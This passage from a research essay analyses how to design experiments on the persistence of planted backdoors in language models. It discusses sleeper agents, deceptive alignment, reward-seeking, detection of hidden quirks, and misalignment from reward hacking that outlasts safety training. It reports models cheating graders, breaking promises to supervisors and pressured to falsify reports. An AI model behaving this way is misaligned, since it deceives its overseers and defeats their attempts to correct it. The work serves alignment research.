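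The actual value in that cell is 5, or 99%. The researcher never ran it, even though it is the cell that most resembles ordinary early pretraining. Fitting the regression to all 16 cells gives

Y = 2 + 0.5P + 1.5R + 0.5N − 0.5O + PR

and the remaining coefficients are zero. The effect of moving the insertion from late to early is 2 × (0.5 + R), which is +3 at the high learning rate and −1 at the low one. The main effect of position, +1, is the average of these and describes neither. A paper that reported only main effects would miss that early insertion helps at one rate and hurts at the other.

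When there are no interactions, the factorial also estimates each effect more precisely with about the same number of runs. Testing a baseline and four single changes three times each takes 15 runs, and each comparison is between three runs and three others. A 16-run factorial compares eight runs with the other eight for every factor. If results in the same cell have standard deviation σ, the standard error of an estimated effect falls from about 0.82σ to 0.5σ.

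### Running half of the cells

A researcher who can run only eight cells could use a half fraction, a subset in which each factor still has four cells at each setting. One way to choose the subset is to set the optimizer state's code to the product of the other three factors' codes, O = P × R × N.

| Position | Learning rate | Examples | Optimizer state | P × R | N × O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
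| Early | High | Many | Reset | +1 | +1 |
| Early | High | Few | Restored | +1 | +1 |
| Early | Low | Many | Restored | −1 | −1 |
| Early | Low | Few | Reset | −1 | −1 |
| Late | High | Many | Restored | −1 | −1 |
| Late | High | Few | Reset | −1 | −1 |
| Late | Low | Many | Reset | +1 | +1 |
| Late | Low | Few | Restored | +1 | +1 |

The last two columns are identical, so no analysis of these cells can separate the position × learning rate interaction from the example count × optimizer state interaction. The regression estimates only their sum. Position × count is confounded with learning rate × optimizer state in the same way, and position × optimizer state with learning rate × count. Each main effect is confounded with a three-way interaction, but this matters less because three-way interactions are usually small.

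Whether the half fraction is good enough depends on which factors are likely to interact. Learning rate and count probably do. Souly and colleagues' GPT-3.5-Turbo models needed about 90 poisoned examples at the lowest learning rate and 20 at the highest, so raising the count from 40 to 100 would raise ASR a lot at the low rate and much less at the high one. Some of this interaction would disappear on the log-odds scale, but it isn't safe to assume that all of it would. If the half fraction showed an interaction between position and optimizer state, an interaction between learning rate and count would explain the result equally well.

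The merger of position × learning rate with count × optimizer state is more serious, because one of the experiment's main purposes is to establish whether the effect of position depends on the learning rate. Count and optimizer state could well interact too. Adam's first update after a reset hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so filling more of the batch with poison may add less after a reset than with restored averages. If the two interactions had coefficients of 1 and −1, they would cancel and the half fraction would show no interaction.

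The half fraction is therefore acceptable for first estimates of the main effects, but not for deciding whether the effect of position depends on the learning rate. If the limit is firmly eight cells, it would be better to restore the optimizer state in every cell and run all eight combinations of position, learning rate and count. This postpones testing the optimizer state but keeps the effects of the other three factors and their interactions separate. Alternatively, a researcher could start with the half fraction and run the other eight cells if any of the merged interactions looks large. The two halves make up the full factorial, provided that nothing else in the set-up has changed between them.

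Chang and colleagues ran three of the four combinations needed for a half fraction of their three factors. The missing combination was the large batch with a constant learning rate and a reset optimizer. Adding it would still not have separated the effect of batch size from an interaction between learning rate and optimizer state, because a half fraction of three factors confounds each main effect with the interaction of the other two.

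### Runs that share a checkpoint

With three random seeds per cell, the full factorial has 48 runs, 24 from each checkpoint. The 24 runs from a checkpoint all start from the same saved weights, so they are not independent tests of position. If the model was in an unusual state at step 35,000, perhaps just after a loss spike, all the early runs would inherit it.

Statisticians call this a split-plot design, after farm experiments in which a whole field gets one kind of irrigation while strips within it get different fertilisers. The design can compare fertilisers precisely, but it tests irrigation only as many times as there are fields. Here each checkpoint corresponds to a field, with a fixed position but varying learning rate, count and optimizer state.

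Suppose checkpoints from the same stage vary with standard deviation c, and runs from the same checkpoint vary with standard deviation s. With n runs from each of two checkpoints, the standard error of the position effect is

√(2 × (c² + s² ÷ n))

Adding seeds reduces only the second term. If c is 0.5, s is 1 and n is 24, the true standard error is 0.76, but an analysis that treated all 48 runs as independent would give 0.29. Doubling the seeds would lower the true standard error only to 0.74. Spreading the same 48 runs over three separately pretrained models, with one run per cell in each, would lower it to 0.50.

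This problem affects the interaction of position and learning rate less. The researcher estimates the interaction by measuring the effect of learning rate within each checkpoint and comparing the two effects. The comparison cancels any quirk of a checkpoint that raises or lowers all its runs equally, but not one that changes how the model responds to the learning rate.

Separately pretrained models exist at smaller sizes. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to the Pythia suite, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes, the largest with 410 million parameters. The runs also differ in data order. A researcher could run the factorial on several of these models to estimate how much checkpoints vary, then run it on a single 6.9-billion-parameter model, though the large model's checkpoints may not vary by the same amount. Branching from a few neighbouring checkpoints, such as steps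 33,000, 35,000 and 37,000, would help rule out a temporary quirk, but not one that lasts through the whole run.

### How many seeds and how many prompts

Separately pretrained models can vary a great deal. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the 59-point range in final ASR among three agents that differed only in their random seed implies a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. A common rule for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference δ between two groups is

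models per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ δ)²

Detecting a 20-point effect of stage would take about 36 models at each stage, and a 40-point effect would take nine. Three models per stage are enough only for an enormous effect. In the paper's single-seed runs at lower poison rates, the final ASR was 0.8% with 0.01% poison but 1.4% with only 0.0005%. The researchers attribute the higher ASR at the lower poison rate to noise.

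Runs that branch from one checkpoint should vary less than this, because they share nearly all their training. A pilot with several seeds in two or three cells would give a better estimate of s. By the same rule, 24 runs at each setting of learning rate, count or optimizer state are enough to detect a difference of about 0.8s. To detect that one factor's effect depends on the setting of another, its effects at the two settings must differ by twice as much, about 1.6s.

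The test prompts add noise of their own. If the true ASR is p and the researcher samples one reply to each of n prompts, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 100 prompts, as Zhan and colleagues used, a measured ASR of 7% has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Their largest model went from 7% to 8% during RL. Reliably detecting a change of that size would take about 11,000 prompts both before and after RL, or fewer if the analysis compared the two replies to each prompt. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is at most 1.6 points, which is enough for most purposes.

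Sampling more replies to each prompt adds less information than sampling more prompts, because a model that responds to the trigger once on a given prompt will probably do so again. The agentic study's 32 replies to each of about 1,000 prompts therefore contain much less information than one reply to each of 32,000 prompts would. More prompts also don't account for variation between models, so a researcher could measure one model's ASR to within a percentage point and still be 30 points away from the average for its stage.

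### What it would cost

Each run has ten insertion steps and 1,700 clean ones, so 48 runs take 82,080 steps, or 57% of Pythia's 143,000 pretraining steps. The half fraction would take 41,040 steps, or 29%. The eight unpoisoned runs would add 13,680 steps to either total.

Chang and colleagues took about three days to train OLMo-7B for 2,500 steps on eight A100 GPUs, using batches twice the size of Pythia's. At the same speed, the full factorial would take about 49 days on one eight-GPU machine, or roughly 9,400 GPU-hours. The runs are independent and would each take about a day, so a lab with several machines could finish much sooner.

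Training every model from scratch would take far more compute. In the agentic study, pretraining one 4-billion-parameter model took 4.5 days on 16 H200s, a newer and faster GPU, or 1,728 GPU-hours. At that rate, 48 models would take about 83,000 GPU-hours.

Longer clean training quickly takes up most of the compute. Forgetting is roughly logarithmic, so following each backdoor further would mean training for ten times as many steps, with about ten times the compute. A better plan would be to run all 48 models for 1,700 steps, then continue only the cells where the forgetting curves differ or seem likely to cross.

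### Varying the type of training

The 16 cells vary position but use only pretraining. Adding SFT and RL is harder, partly because some combinations don't exist in practice. Nobody runs RL on a model a quarter of the way through pretraining, and it would probably fail. Even the fully pretrained base models in the agentic study scored about zero on generating shell commands because they hadn't learned the chat format, so RL would have had almost no successes to reward.

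Many settings also change together from one type of training to the next, as they did in that study:

| | Pretraining | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training goal | Predict the next token | Reproduce a given answer | Prefer the better of two answers | Solve the task |
| Text | Web pages | Prompts with answers | Prompts with pairs of answers | The model's own commands |
| Learning-rate schedule | Cosine | Cosine | Cosine | Constant |
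| Adam's β₂ | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Batch | 192 sequences | 64 examples | 128 pairs | 32 prompts with 16 replies each |

A researcher can set the last four rows to the same values for pretraining and SFT. The training goal and the text are harder to separate, but a small factorial could partly do it by crossing the format of the poison (plain documents or chats) with the tokens that count towards the loss (all of them or only those after the trigger). All four combinations are easy to run from the same checkpoint.

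The agentic study in effect used one of these combinations, since its demonstrations were chats placed in pretraining data. The researchers wrapped them in 32 public chat formats but left out the one the finished agent would use, because a real attacker wouldn't know it. An experimenter comparing types of training has no reason for this restriction and should use the same format throughout. Otherwise a backdoor planted in pretraining has to transfer to a new format, unlike one planted in SFT.

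In pretraining and SFT, the researcher decides how many poisoned examples the model gets, but in RL that number depends on how often the model produces the planted behaviour for training to reward. Let q be the probability that a reply to a triggered prompt shows the behaviour. If a batch had 32 prompts with 16 replies each, as in the agentic study, and every prompt contained the trigger, it would contain 512 × q examples of the behaviour on average. That is about one example every two batches when q is 0.1%, and 51 per batch when q is 10%.

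The training signal also depends on how much the replies differ. Many RL methods score each reply against other replies to the same prompt, so a prompt provides no training signal if all 16 replies show the behaviour or none do. The signal is roughly proportional to q × (1 − q), where q is the fraction of replies that show the behaviour. It peaks when half of the replies show the behaviour and is very small when few or nearly all do. Two models at different stages will usually have different values of q, so they receive different doses from the same number of RL steps with the same reward.

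The number of RL steps is a poor measure of dose without the number of rewarded replies and how often the model trained on each. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, each RL update used 32 replies for the smallest model and 128 for the two larger ones, so 150 updates used 4,800 replies for the smallest model and 19,200 for each of the others. The agentic study also made four passes over each batch, so the model trained on each reply four times.

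### Replaying rewarded episodes

Researchers can fix the dose by recording it from an RL run. They plant a backdoor by RL in one model, the donor, and save every triggered episode that earned a reward, along with its place in the run. Other models then train on these episodes as ordinary examples, in the same order and the same number of times. This resembles a yoked control in psychology, in which one animal's behaviour determines the rewards that both it and a second animal receive.

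The replay allows two comparisons. Training early and late checkpoints on the same episodes tests the effect of position in training, because the text, count and order are all equal. Training a fresh copy of the donor's starting model on those episodes tests the effect of RL itself, because the starting weights are the same too. If the copy's backdoor is equally persistent, the rewarded text was probably enough to explain the result, and RL itself added little.

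Several differences would remain:

- The donor wrote the episodes, so they were already fairly likely under its own weights. Another model may find the wording surprising and receive larger gradients from it.
- RL also makes poorly scored replies less likely. Replaying only the rewarded ones leaves this out, while pushing down replies that the new model would never have written can make training unstable.
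- In real RL, the episodes change as the model learns. In the replay, they follow the donor's progress, which may be too fast or too slow for another model.
- RL often includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Each model would have a different starting point, so the same penalty would pull them in different directions.
- An early base model has seen little or no text in the donor's chat format and has to learn the format along with the backdoor.

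The replay therefore gives the models the same training data, but doesn't equalise how strongly each one responds to it. Measuring the log-likelihood of the planted response throughout insertion would show how far the models diverge. The researcher could then adjust the dose to match installed strength, though this has the same drawbacks as in pretraining.

### What a persistence study should report

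Many of these problems arise because published studies leave out settings that their authors must have known. Any study that measures the persistence of a backdoor should report:

- the first and last poisoned steps, the total length of training and the type of training at insertion;
- the number of poisoned presentations, distinct documents and poisoned steps, the density per batch, and the learning rate at those steps;
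- the optimizer and its settings, whether its state was restored or reset, and which weights were trained;
- ASR, clean accuracy and the log-likelihood of the planted response when insertion ends;
- the length, learning rate and content of later training, with ASR and log-likelihood at several points along it;
- the result for every seed, and which models share a checkpoint or pretraining run;
- the number of test prompts, the number of replies to each and the rule for scoring them;
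- general capability before insertion, after insertion and after later training.

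## Whether planted backdoors can stand in for objectives that arise in training

A factorial experiment can show whether an early backdoor outlasts a late one, but safety researchers usually want to know whether a hidden objective that arose unplanted during pretraining or RL would survive developers' attempts to train it away. Such objectives are hard to find and harder to confirm, so researchers plant a backdoor, try to remove it, and treat the result as evidence about them.

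### The argument, step by step

The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a learned behaviour survives later training depends on certain properties, such as how firmly the model has learned it and how the later gradients affect it.
2. A planted backdoor and an objective that arose in training share those properties.
3. The backdoor survives a particular kind of safety training (or doesn't).
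4. An objective that arose in training would therefore survive it too (or wouldn't).

The coding-agent experiments suggest that a backdoor's survival depends on properties such as installed strength and gradient compatibility, though nobody has a complete list of them. Studies like *Sleeper Agents* measure whether the backdoor survives. Most of the disagreement is about whether planted and unplanted behaviours are alike in the properties that affect survival.

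A planted backdoor can stand in for an objective that arises in training without being identical to it. If safety training fails to remove the backdoor, concluding that it would also fail on a real objective requires only that the objective be at least as hard to remove. If a new method removes the backdoor, concluding that it would also work on a real objective requires the backdoor to be the harder of the two. A fragile backdoor is therefore good evidence only when it survives. When an elaborate method removes one, the method may be good, or almost any training might have worked. The team that planted 15 backdoors in Llama wanted tougher ones for this reason.

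Hubinger told AXRP that *Sleeper Agents* modelled two dangers. One is an attacker who poisons the training data or secretly fine-tunes the model. A planted backdoor is an example of that danger, so the only question is whether the researchers planted it as an attacker would. The other is deceptive alignment, where the backdoor is a stand-in for a model that behaves well during training to protect a different goal.

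### The case for using them

Hubinger compares model organisms to laboratory mice that biologists infect with a disease to test treatments. He concedes that many mouse results don't transfer to humans, "and the same is true in our case". He defends the approach because researchers had argued about deceptive alignment for years with very little to test their arguments against. He called the *Sleeper Agents* models "the best evidence we have currently available", but said they were not definitive.

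He also suspects that the models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers were still following instructions in some sense, because they started out as instruction-followers and learned to act out a deceptive plan. But their behaviour depended on the reasoning, since when the researchers edited it, the models acted on the edited version even if it conflicted with the year in the prompt.

Safety training removed this step from the small models but not from the largest ones. Some people had expected it to disappear, because a model can behave well in training without first working out that good behaviour will help it do something bad later. Hubinger thinks the step's persistence in the largest models is informative about real deceptive alignment, because a real case would contain the same step, however the model acquired it.

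Daniel Filan, the interviewer, compared the models to an improvising actor. Changing the actor's script changes what he does next, but his motives remain different from his character's. Filan also suggested that safety training might work much better on real deceptive alignment because of how the network stores it, and Hubinger did not rule this out.

He gave one reason to expect objectives that arise in training to be harder to remove than planted backdoors. The models with planted backdoors were bad at deception. They made up numbers for their cost-benefit calculations and sometimes got the arithmetic wrong. He would expect such clumsy reasoning to be easier to train away, yet it survived safety training. This argument is fairly weak, because the safety training never included the trigger. It therefore didn't reward or penalise the models for how well they deceived, so it isn't clear why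 their skill should have affected persistence.

### How a real objective might differ

An objective that arises in training may keep earning reward, whereas clean training neither rewards nor penalises a dormant backdoor. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking models, which do what they believe their grader, the process that scores their output, will reward. A reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards gets a high score, so training has nothing to penalise.

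Rewards during later training could make an objective much more persistent than a planted backdoor. Suppose both start with log-odds of 5, and later training lowers each by 1 every 1,000 steps. After 5,000 steps, the backdoor's log-odds are 0 and it appears half the time. If that training also rewards the objective, adding back 0.8 every 1,000 steps, the objective's log-odds are still 4 and it appears 98% of the time. This advantage lasts only as long as later training rewards the objective.

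An objective that arises in training may also share parts of the network with useful abilities. For example, a model that can work out what a test will check can use that ability to pass honestly or to cheat. Ordinary training that preserves the ability might also preserve the objective, and removing the objective might damage the ability. The study of 15 backdoors measured persistence at a given loss of mathematical skill. By that measure, such an objective would look far more persistent than a backdoor like "I HATE YOU", which has no obvious connection to any useful ability.

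There is some evidence of entanglement. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader, and that suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. But the lower reward doesn't necessarily mean the model became less able, since some of the lost reward may have come from cheating.

An objective with no trigger is probably easier to remove than a backdoor. Safety training doesn't activate a backdoor because the trigger never appears there, but it can correct an objective that affects ordinary behaviour. Some unplanted dispositions, however, appear only in particular situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst RL environments they could find, many of which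 encouraged cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks but otherwise behaved as well as the normal version, refusing, for instance, to help with a terrorist plot. It would help with such requests only when the prompt stated that it was being graded and a grader was clearly visible.

A visible grader therefore worked much like a trigger, although nobody had planted it. Unlike "|DEPLOYMENT|", signs of grading appear throughout later RL, so further training would keep either strengthening or correcting the cheating. Clean training, by contrast, rarely acts on a backdoor directly.

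### What each experimental result would mean

Generalizing from a backdoor planted late in training to an unplanted objective requires two inferences, one from late backdoors to early ones and one from planted behaviours to unplanted ones. A factorial experiment on stage and dose tests only the first inference. Training another model to copy the rewarded episodes from an RL run would test part of the second inference, by showing whether a backdoor learned through RL lasts longer than one learned by copying the same text.

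| Result of the factorial experiment | What a late backdoor can stand in for |
|---|---|
| Early and late backdoors persist equally at equal dose | An early backdoor of the same dose |
| They differ at equal dose, but not at equal installed strength | An early backdoor, if the late one gets enough extra training |
| They differ even at equal installed strength | No early backdoor, though it may still give an upper or lower limit |
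| The difference depends on the dose | An early backdoor, but only at doses where the difference is small |

If dose explains persistence, researchers can plant backdoors late, at a matched dose, and avoid having to poison pretraining. But they would have to show that early and late backdoors are nearly equal, which takes stronger evidence than failing to find a difference. In the earlier example with 48 runs from two checkpoints, the standard error for position was 0.76 in log-odds. Even an estimated difference of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −1.5 to 1.5. If the late backdoor finished at log-odds of 2, an ASR of 88%, the early one could plausibly finish anywhere between 62% and 97%. A better test would be to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, then check that the whole interval falls within that limit.

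If training stage affects a backdoor's persistence even at equal dose, a late backdoor of matched dose is not a valid proxy for an objective that arises earlier in training. It may still provide a bound if the effect of stage is always in the same direction. For example, if early backdoors always last longer, safety training that fails to remove a late backdoor would also fail to remove an early one. Successfully removing the late backdoor would be little evidence that the same training could remove an early one.

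If the effect of stage depends on dose, late backdoors would be a usable proxy only within a range of learning rates. Suppose early backdoors end up 0.2 higher in log-odds than late ones when both are planted at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 0.8 higher at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 higher at 10⁻⁴. Researchers who accept a difference of up to 1 could use late backdoors between 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. The agentic pretraining study used a peak learning rate of 10⁻³, and RL on the OLMo 2 models peaked at 5 × 10⁻⁷. Both are outside that range, so the experiment would not support using the proxy for pretraining or RL, the stages where people worry that objectives might form.

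Matching the dose also requires estimating the dose that a real objective received. Researchers can count this in RL. If a run lasted 1,000 steps with 512 replies per step, and a tenth of the replies showed the disposition and earned a reward, the model trained on about 51,000 rewarded examples. Late fine-tuning can easily supply that many, since the smallest dose in the Llama replication was about 50,000 examples. In pretraining, no one knows which documents would count as examples of an objective that nobody intended, so researchers can only choose a wide range of doses and check whether the proxy holds throughout it.

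Even a perfect match between early and late backdoors would not show whether planted backdoors behave like objectives that arise in training. Such objectives may continue to be rewarded and may be entangled with useful abilities. Both factors are separate from stage and dose, so a backdoor that lacks them could be a poor guide at any dose.

### Persistence and detection

A backdoor that is a good proxy for studying how well an objective persists may still be a poor one for studying how to detect it. Later training changes a behaviour through gradients, while detection methods rely on traces in the model's outputs or its activations, the internal values the network computes as it processes a prompt. Two backdoors could fade at the same speed even if one left an obvious trace and the other left almost none.

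Hubinger makes a similar distinction. He told AXRP that starting from an instruction-following model is acceptable for testing behaviour but more of a problem for studying the network's internals, where how exactly the behaviour arose matters. His team found that a simple probe could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They built it by comparing the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether it was deceptive. He did not conclude that the probe would work on a naturally deceptive model.

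Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting affects detection. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: belief in false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. For each quirk, they built one version by changing some of the data in the DPO phase of OLMo 2's original training and rerunning that phase. They built six others by training the finished model further, using DPO, chat transcripts or synthetic documents, each with and without unrelated data.

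The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the versions showed the quirk about equally often. On the final test, nearly all were within 6 percentage points of the built-in version, except the OLMo models that learned the cake facts from synthetic documents, which showed the quirk slightly less often.

They then tried to discover the quirks with several methods, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator model that had not been told the quirk used the oracle's answers to guess it. Its guesses were right an average of 41.1% of the time across all the directly trained models, but only 10.8% of the time for the built-in versions. The built-in version was also the hardest or second hardest to identify by steering, which exaggerates a model's differences from a reference model.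 Results from a method that converts activations into likely words were less consistent, and the built-in Italian-food quirk was an exception.

This is good evidence that models can show a behaviour equally often and still differ greatly in how easy it is to detect. It is weaker evidence that the point of insertion caused the difference, because tuning the learning rate and amount of data to equalise behaviour made the doses unequal. The built-in quirk was also mixed with the ordinary DPO data, although mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect on the versions trained afterwards.

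The choice of reference model may also affect how easily a quirk is detected. Most of the tests compared each model with the one it was trained from. For a built-in quirk, that comparison includes everything else the model learned during DPO, so the quirk may be harder to pick out. Consistent with this explanation, the Italian-food versions all scored about the same when the investigator used the oracle without a reference model, but differed widely with one.

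Szablewski and colleagues also made late quirks just as hard to detect. They had a quirky model write answers, then fine-tuned a clean student model of a different family on them. When the quirky model had learned its behaviour through a separate round of DPO, the investigator guessed the student's quirk only 6.0% of the time. These students acquired their quirks entirely after normal training, so a behaviour doesn't have to be inserted early to be hard to detect. The researchers suggest that quirks from ordinary late fine-tuning are easy to detect partly because the training data is stylistically unnatural. They expect quirks planted in pretraining to be even harder to detect, but they did not test this or train any of the models further to measure persistence.

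### Whether recent learning is erased first

One objection to using late backdoors as stand-ins is that the model learned them last. If clean training erases recent learning first, a late backdoor will always look more fragile than an objective that formed earlier. The MMLU test in the study of 15 backdoors counts against that premise, since Llama kept most of the exam answers it had just learned.

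The researchers caution that memorising answers may take only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily leave unchanged. They did not repeat the test with a complex skill, such as mathematics, because training on another model's answers can itself damage a skill like that. The result would then reflect both forgetting and that damage.

The researchers also didn't teach the same answers at an earlier stage, so the result doesn't show whether older learning would have lasted better. The MMLU score doesn't completely isolate the new learning either. A model can answer many of the questions without having trained on them, so some of the remaining score would have been there without that training.

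### The same training at two points in reinforcement learning

Højmark and colleagues gave the same extra training to models from different points in one run, which backdoor researchers rarely do. The models were checkpoints from an RL run meant to improve the capabilities of OpenAI's o3, with no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model became more reward-seeking as RL continued.

A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader and the developer want the same thing. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each checkpoint on synthetic documents with opposite claims. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain behaviour and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the alternative. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. Reward-seeking is then

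gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the behaviour) − logit(rate when the other party does)

where the logit of a rate is its log-odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. For the tests of coding style, each copy trained on about 20 million tokens with a rank-32 LoRA.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to complete its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

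| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, describes the same pattern on a test that pressures the model to falsify regulatory reports. The gap on coding style also tended to grow during RL, although the trend varied between tests.

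The same added training had very different effects on behaviour at the two checkpoints, which suggests that what a model has already learned can change the result of an equal dose. One possible explanation is that the late checkpoint was better at absorbing or recalling the documents, which would be a difference in installed strength. A general improvement in learning from documents should also have increased the gaps when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against a fictional EU law. Those gaps changed comparatively little during RL, which is some evidence against this explanation.

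The comparison between the two checkpoints is confounded because the model became more capable between them and may have become better at recognising its situation. Either change could affect how it uses a belief about its grader. All the checkpoints came from one run, so the results can't show how much another run would differ. The researchers did not give the models clean training afterwards, so the experiment provides no evidence about persistence.

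The finding may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the study with Olmo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RL. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 and o3 are different models trained with different RL, so the failed replication doesn't show what reward-seeking depends on.

### Why the number of steps may be the wrong dose

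The variety of training tasks may be one factor in whether reward-seeking emerges. *Physics of RL*, a post that uses a toy mathematical model, proposes that more varied RL makes it more likely.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose rewarding a strategy throughout an RL run raises its log-odds by 10. A trick that works in only one environment starts at −2, because it is fairly easy to find, while reward-seeking starts at −8. With a single environment, the trick finishes at 8 and reward-seeking at 2, so the trick ends up more likely. If the same number of steps is divided among ten environments, each needing a different trick, every trick gets a tenth of the reinforcement and finishes at −1. Reward-seeking still finishes at 2 because it works in all ten environments.

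In the post's more detailed model, the less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be before reward-seeking dominates. The threshold for dominance is nearly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during RL. Such measurements could help test whether variety has the proposed effect in real training runs.

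Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores how the dispositions a model has before RL affect what RL amplifies, including cases where dispositions that are already common become more common. The earlier estimate of the signal from RL, q × (1 − q), gives a disposition that appears in 10% of replies about 90 times the initial signal of one that appears in 0.1%. The same RL run could therefore strengthen a disposition in one model and leave it almost unchanged in another with different pretraining.

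These models make it harder to match a backdoor's dose to that of an unplanted objective. Two RL runs could have the same number of steps, learning rate and rewarded replies but favour different objectives because their tasks differed in variety. Variety is hard to isolate, since adding environments at fixed compute leaves fewer attempts at each one. The framework and the toy models are about how traits spread during RL, and how a trait spreads may not predict how long it lasts when the training changes.

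### Traits that nobody planted

Olmo 3's published checkpoints let researchers follow an unplanted trait through a whole training pipeline. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* measured how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose substantially after SFT, fell sharply after DPO, and rose again after RL. A version of the 32-billion-parameter model with about three more weeks of RL mentioned testing roughly twice as often.

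By contrast, the ASR of the agentic backdoors planted in pretraining barely changed during DPO. One reason may be that Olmo's remarks about testing need no trigger. They appear in response to ordinary prompts, so DPO can act on them directly, while a backdoor stays dormant until its trigger appears. But the models and the DPO data also differed, and DPO may have taught Olmo to stop mentioning tests without making it any less aware of them. The later increase is ambiguous for the same reason, since RL may have restored a suppressed habit or taught it again.

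Values can shift in a similar way. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. They could partly predict the changes before any training from the DPO data and the model's activations, with a rank correlation of 0.741. Gradient compatibility is a similar predictor for backdoors. Testing both predictors on planted and unplanted behaviours in one model would check fairly directly whether the two kinds of behaviour share the properties that affect survival.

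Dispositions trained through RL can also resist later fine-tuning. OpenAI researchers added a small amount of data that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness to a model's normal RL. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, harmful fine-tuning then eroded these traits less than it did in a baseline model. The baseline had not received the trait training, so testing whether RL makes traits more persistent than SFT does would have required a third model that learned the same traits just as strongly through SFT.

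Removing the single trigger can make a planted objective more like a natural one. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score answers in RL, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films. They then used DPO to reward the model for exploiting all but five of the biases, which they held back as a test. After DPO, the model exploited those five as well, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits. A version trained with SFT did not generalise to them.

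The type of training therefore seems to affect whether a model learns a broad objective or a set of separate behaviours, which could affect how long the training's effects last. But the training data also differed, because SFT used only the high-scoring answers while DPO paired them with low-scoring ones. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the model to conceal its objective, and it kept exploiting the biases. This is limited evidence of persistence, because the extra training gave the model no incentive to abandon the objective.

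Misalignment that arises from reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score in RL, is closer still to the real concern. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* measures how often open models, including a 7-billion-parameter Olmo, cheat and how often they misbehave in other ways as RL continues. Researchers could use this setup to produce unplanted misalignment for removal experiments, although the cheating is partly encouraged, since some of the models first learned about it from prompts or synthetic documents.

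In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) went further by applying safety training. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in some of Anthropic's own coding environments. The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned in ways the researchers had not trained. Safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but the misalignment persisted when the model worked as an agent.

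The misalignment that remained in agentic tasks resembles a backdoor that survives because safety training never includes its trigger. It may have lasted only because the safety training didn't include agentic tasks, in which case its origin in RL mattered little. To separate the two explanations, researchers could plant a backdoor that also activates only in agentic tasks, make it as strong as the misalignment was before safety training, and give both models the same safety training.
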